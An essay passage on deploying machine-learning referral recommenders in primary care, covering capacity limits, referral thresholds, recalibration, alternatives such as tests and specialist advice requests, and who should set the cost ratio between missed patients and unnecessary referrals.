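Specialists sometimes don't have enough places for everyone referred. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the net benefit that remains under such a limit the realized net benefit. If specialists could see only 300 more people and the clinic chose them at random from the top 1,000, it would find 24 patients and make 276 unnecessary referrals. The gain would fall from 34 to about 10. Choosing the 300 with the highest scores should do better. The paper's example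 is an intensive care unit with three free beds. Converting surgical beds for very high-risk patients recovers some of the lost benefit but makes each false positive more harmful.

### Wrong threshold or wrong order

The software ranked most of the 80 missed patients in the top group sensibly but set the referral threshold too high, so lowering it would find them with a tolerable number of unnecessary referrals. The 30 missed patients in the rest need a different fix. They score below thousands of people who don't need a specialist, so a threshold low enough to include them would also mean referring most of those people.

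Rescaling the scores doesn't help the 30 either, because the standard method of recalibration, which adjusts predicted risks to match observed ones, keeps patients in the same order (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). To move the 30 up the list, developers have to change the model's input data or what it predicts. If the records can't distinguish heart failure from lung disease, the model needs new data, such as a heart marker test. If it was trained on past referrals or past costs, it needs a better label, such as a specialist's judgment.

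The clinic can also write a separate rule for a group that the model ranks badly. In the cohort, referring all 400 patients whose breathlessness was attributed to lung disease and who had no marker test would find 20 of the 30, with 19 unnecessary referrals for each patient found. That is just acceptable if the clinic's limit is 20. The last 10 are spread across another 8,500 patients, and referring all of them would mean 849 unnecessary referrals for each patient found. No rule based on the existing scores would find these 10 at an acceptable ratio.

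### Cheaper steps than a referral

A blood test would be a more sensible first step for the group of 400 than specialist appointments. English cancer care already starts with a test for some symptoms, and NICE doesn't apply its 3% threshold to primary care tests that can replace a referral. In Moore and colleagues' sample, 1,776 people had bowel symptoms that qualified them for a stool test but not for immediate referral. The researchers estimated that 282 of them would test positive and go on to a specialist. But some people with cancer will test negative, so the clinic still needs a plan for symptoms that persist.

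An examination by a more expert clinician can serve the same purpose. NICE's *Surveillance of suspected cancer* (2020) discusses mouth symptoms that carry a cancer risk of less than 3% when a patient first reports them. The guideline committee thought the risk could exceed 3% among patients whom such a clinician had examined and still suspected of having cancer. It accepted a short delay in return for fewer unnecessary referrals. The review also records the objection that the extra examination limits access for people with fewer resources.

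Another option is to ask a specialist for written advice, which the English health service calls Advice and Guidance. Cancer Research UK suggests it for patients who don't meet the referral criteria when the doctor is unsure what to do, which describes much of the top 1,000. Suppose an advice request costs a tenth as much as an unnecessary referral. Suppose also that specialists reading the requests pick out 72 of the 80 patients who need to be seen, and ask to see 92 of the 920 who don't. With a miss costing 20 unnecessary referrals, the options compare as follows:

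| What the clinic does with the top 1,000 | Patients found | Cost of misses | Cost of unnecessary referrals | Cost of advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Refers them all | 80 | 0 | 920 | 0 | 920 |
| Asks for advice first | 72 | 160 | 92 | 100 | 352 |

Asking specialists for advice is by far the best option here, but that depends on how well they can judge a patient from a written request. If they recognised fewer than about 55% of the patients in need, referring everyone in the group would be better.

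Family doctors in England made about 318,000 advice requests a month in early 2026, according to the magazine *Pulse*. Their contract now requires them to use the advice service before or instead of a planned referral where clinically appropriate. From April to December 2025, over 1.2 million requests, or 45.9% of the total, did not lead to a hospital referral at that time, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners*, though the doctor can still refer the patient later.

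These counts don't show how many of those 1.2 million patients turned out to need a specialist. Hospitals have also had a reason to keep the number high. Nuffield Trust's *Will specialist advice and guidance reduce the waiting list for planned care* explains that a 2022 recovery plan let them count such "diverted" requests toward their activity targets. In April 2026 the Royal College of General Practitioners welcomed NHS England's decision not to impose a rigid 25% target for using advice before referral, and warned that a target could have created barriers to timely care (RCGP, 2026). Developers shouldn't train a recommender on diverted requests as though none of those patients had needed a referral.

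The step that uses the fewest resources is a planned recheck, in which the clinician sees the patient again after a fixed time and refers if the problem remains. It suits conditions that change slowly. It needs a date and a named person responsible, because people put rechecks off. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians postponed 182 blood pressure alerts, 18 of them more than once.

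### Who should set the cost ratio

Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be chosen for medical reasons rather than to maximize a statistic. One popular statistic, the Youden index (sensitivity + specificity − 1), gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which is almost never right in medicine.

Doctors can disagree widely about the medical considerations, though. Van Calster and colleagues describe ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant and helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced reasonable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon would accept up to 19 unnecessary operations to treat one cancer properly, and at 40%, up to 1.5.

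Patients' preferences depend on what they are asked. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 87% of participants who considered a hypothetical 1% risk of cancer chose to have a test, and 89% did so at a risk of 10%. This suggests most people would want a testing threshold below 1%. But *Quantifying patient preferences for symptomatic breast clinic referral*, a small study of 35 women, found that the preferences of 25 favored watchful waiting over referral to a breast clinic. When the researchers raised the probability of finding cancer after the wait to 18%, the preferences of only 10 still favored waiting.

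A patient deciding whether to have a test has little reason to consider whose appointment it delays. A health service has to consider those delays, but it may also give too much weight to its own budget. Under the design in *Learning from Disagreement*, a contract that makes referrals expensive would raise the threshold for referral without anyone deciding that missed patients matter less.

NICE's approach avoids some of these problems. A public committee set the 3% threshold and published its reasons, and NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated April 2026) tells professionals to consider the guideline alongside each patient's needs, preferences and values. A clinic could do the same for a recommender on a smaller scale, with patients and specialists on the committee. It should write down the ratio, and whose burdens it includes, before anyone calculates how many referrals the ratio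 would produce.
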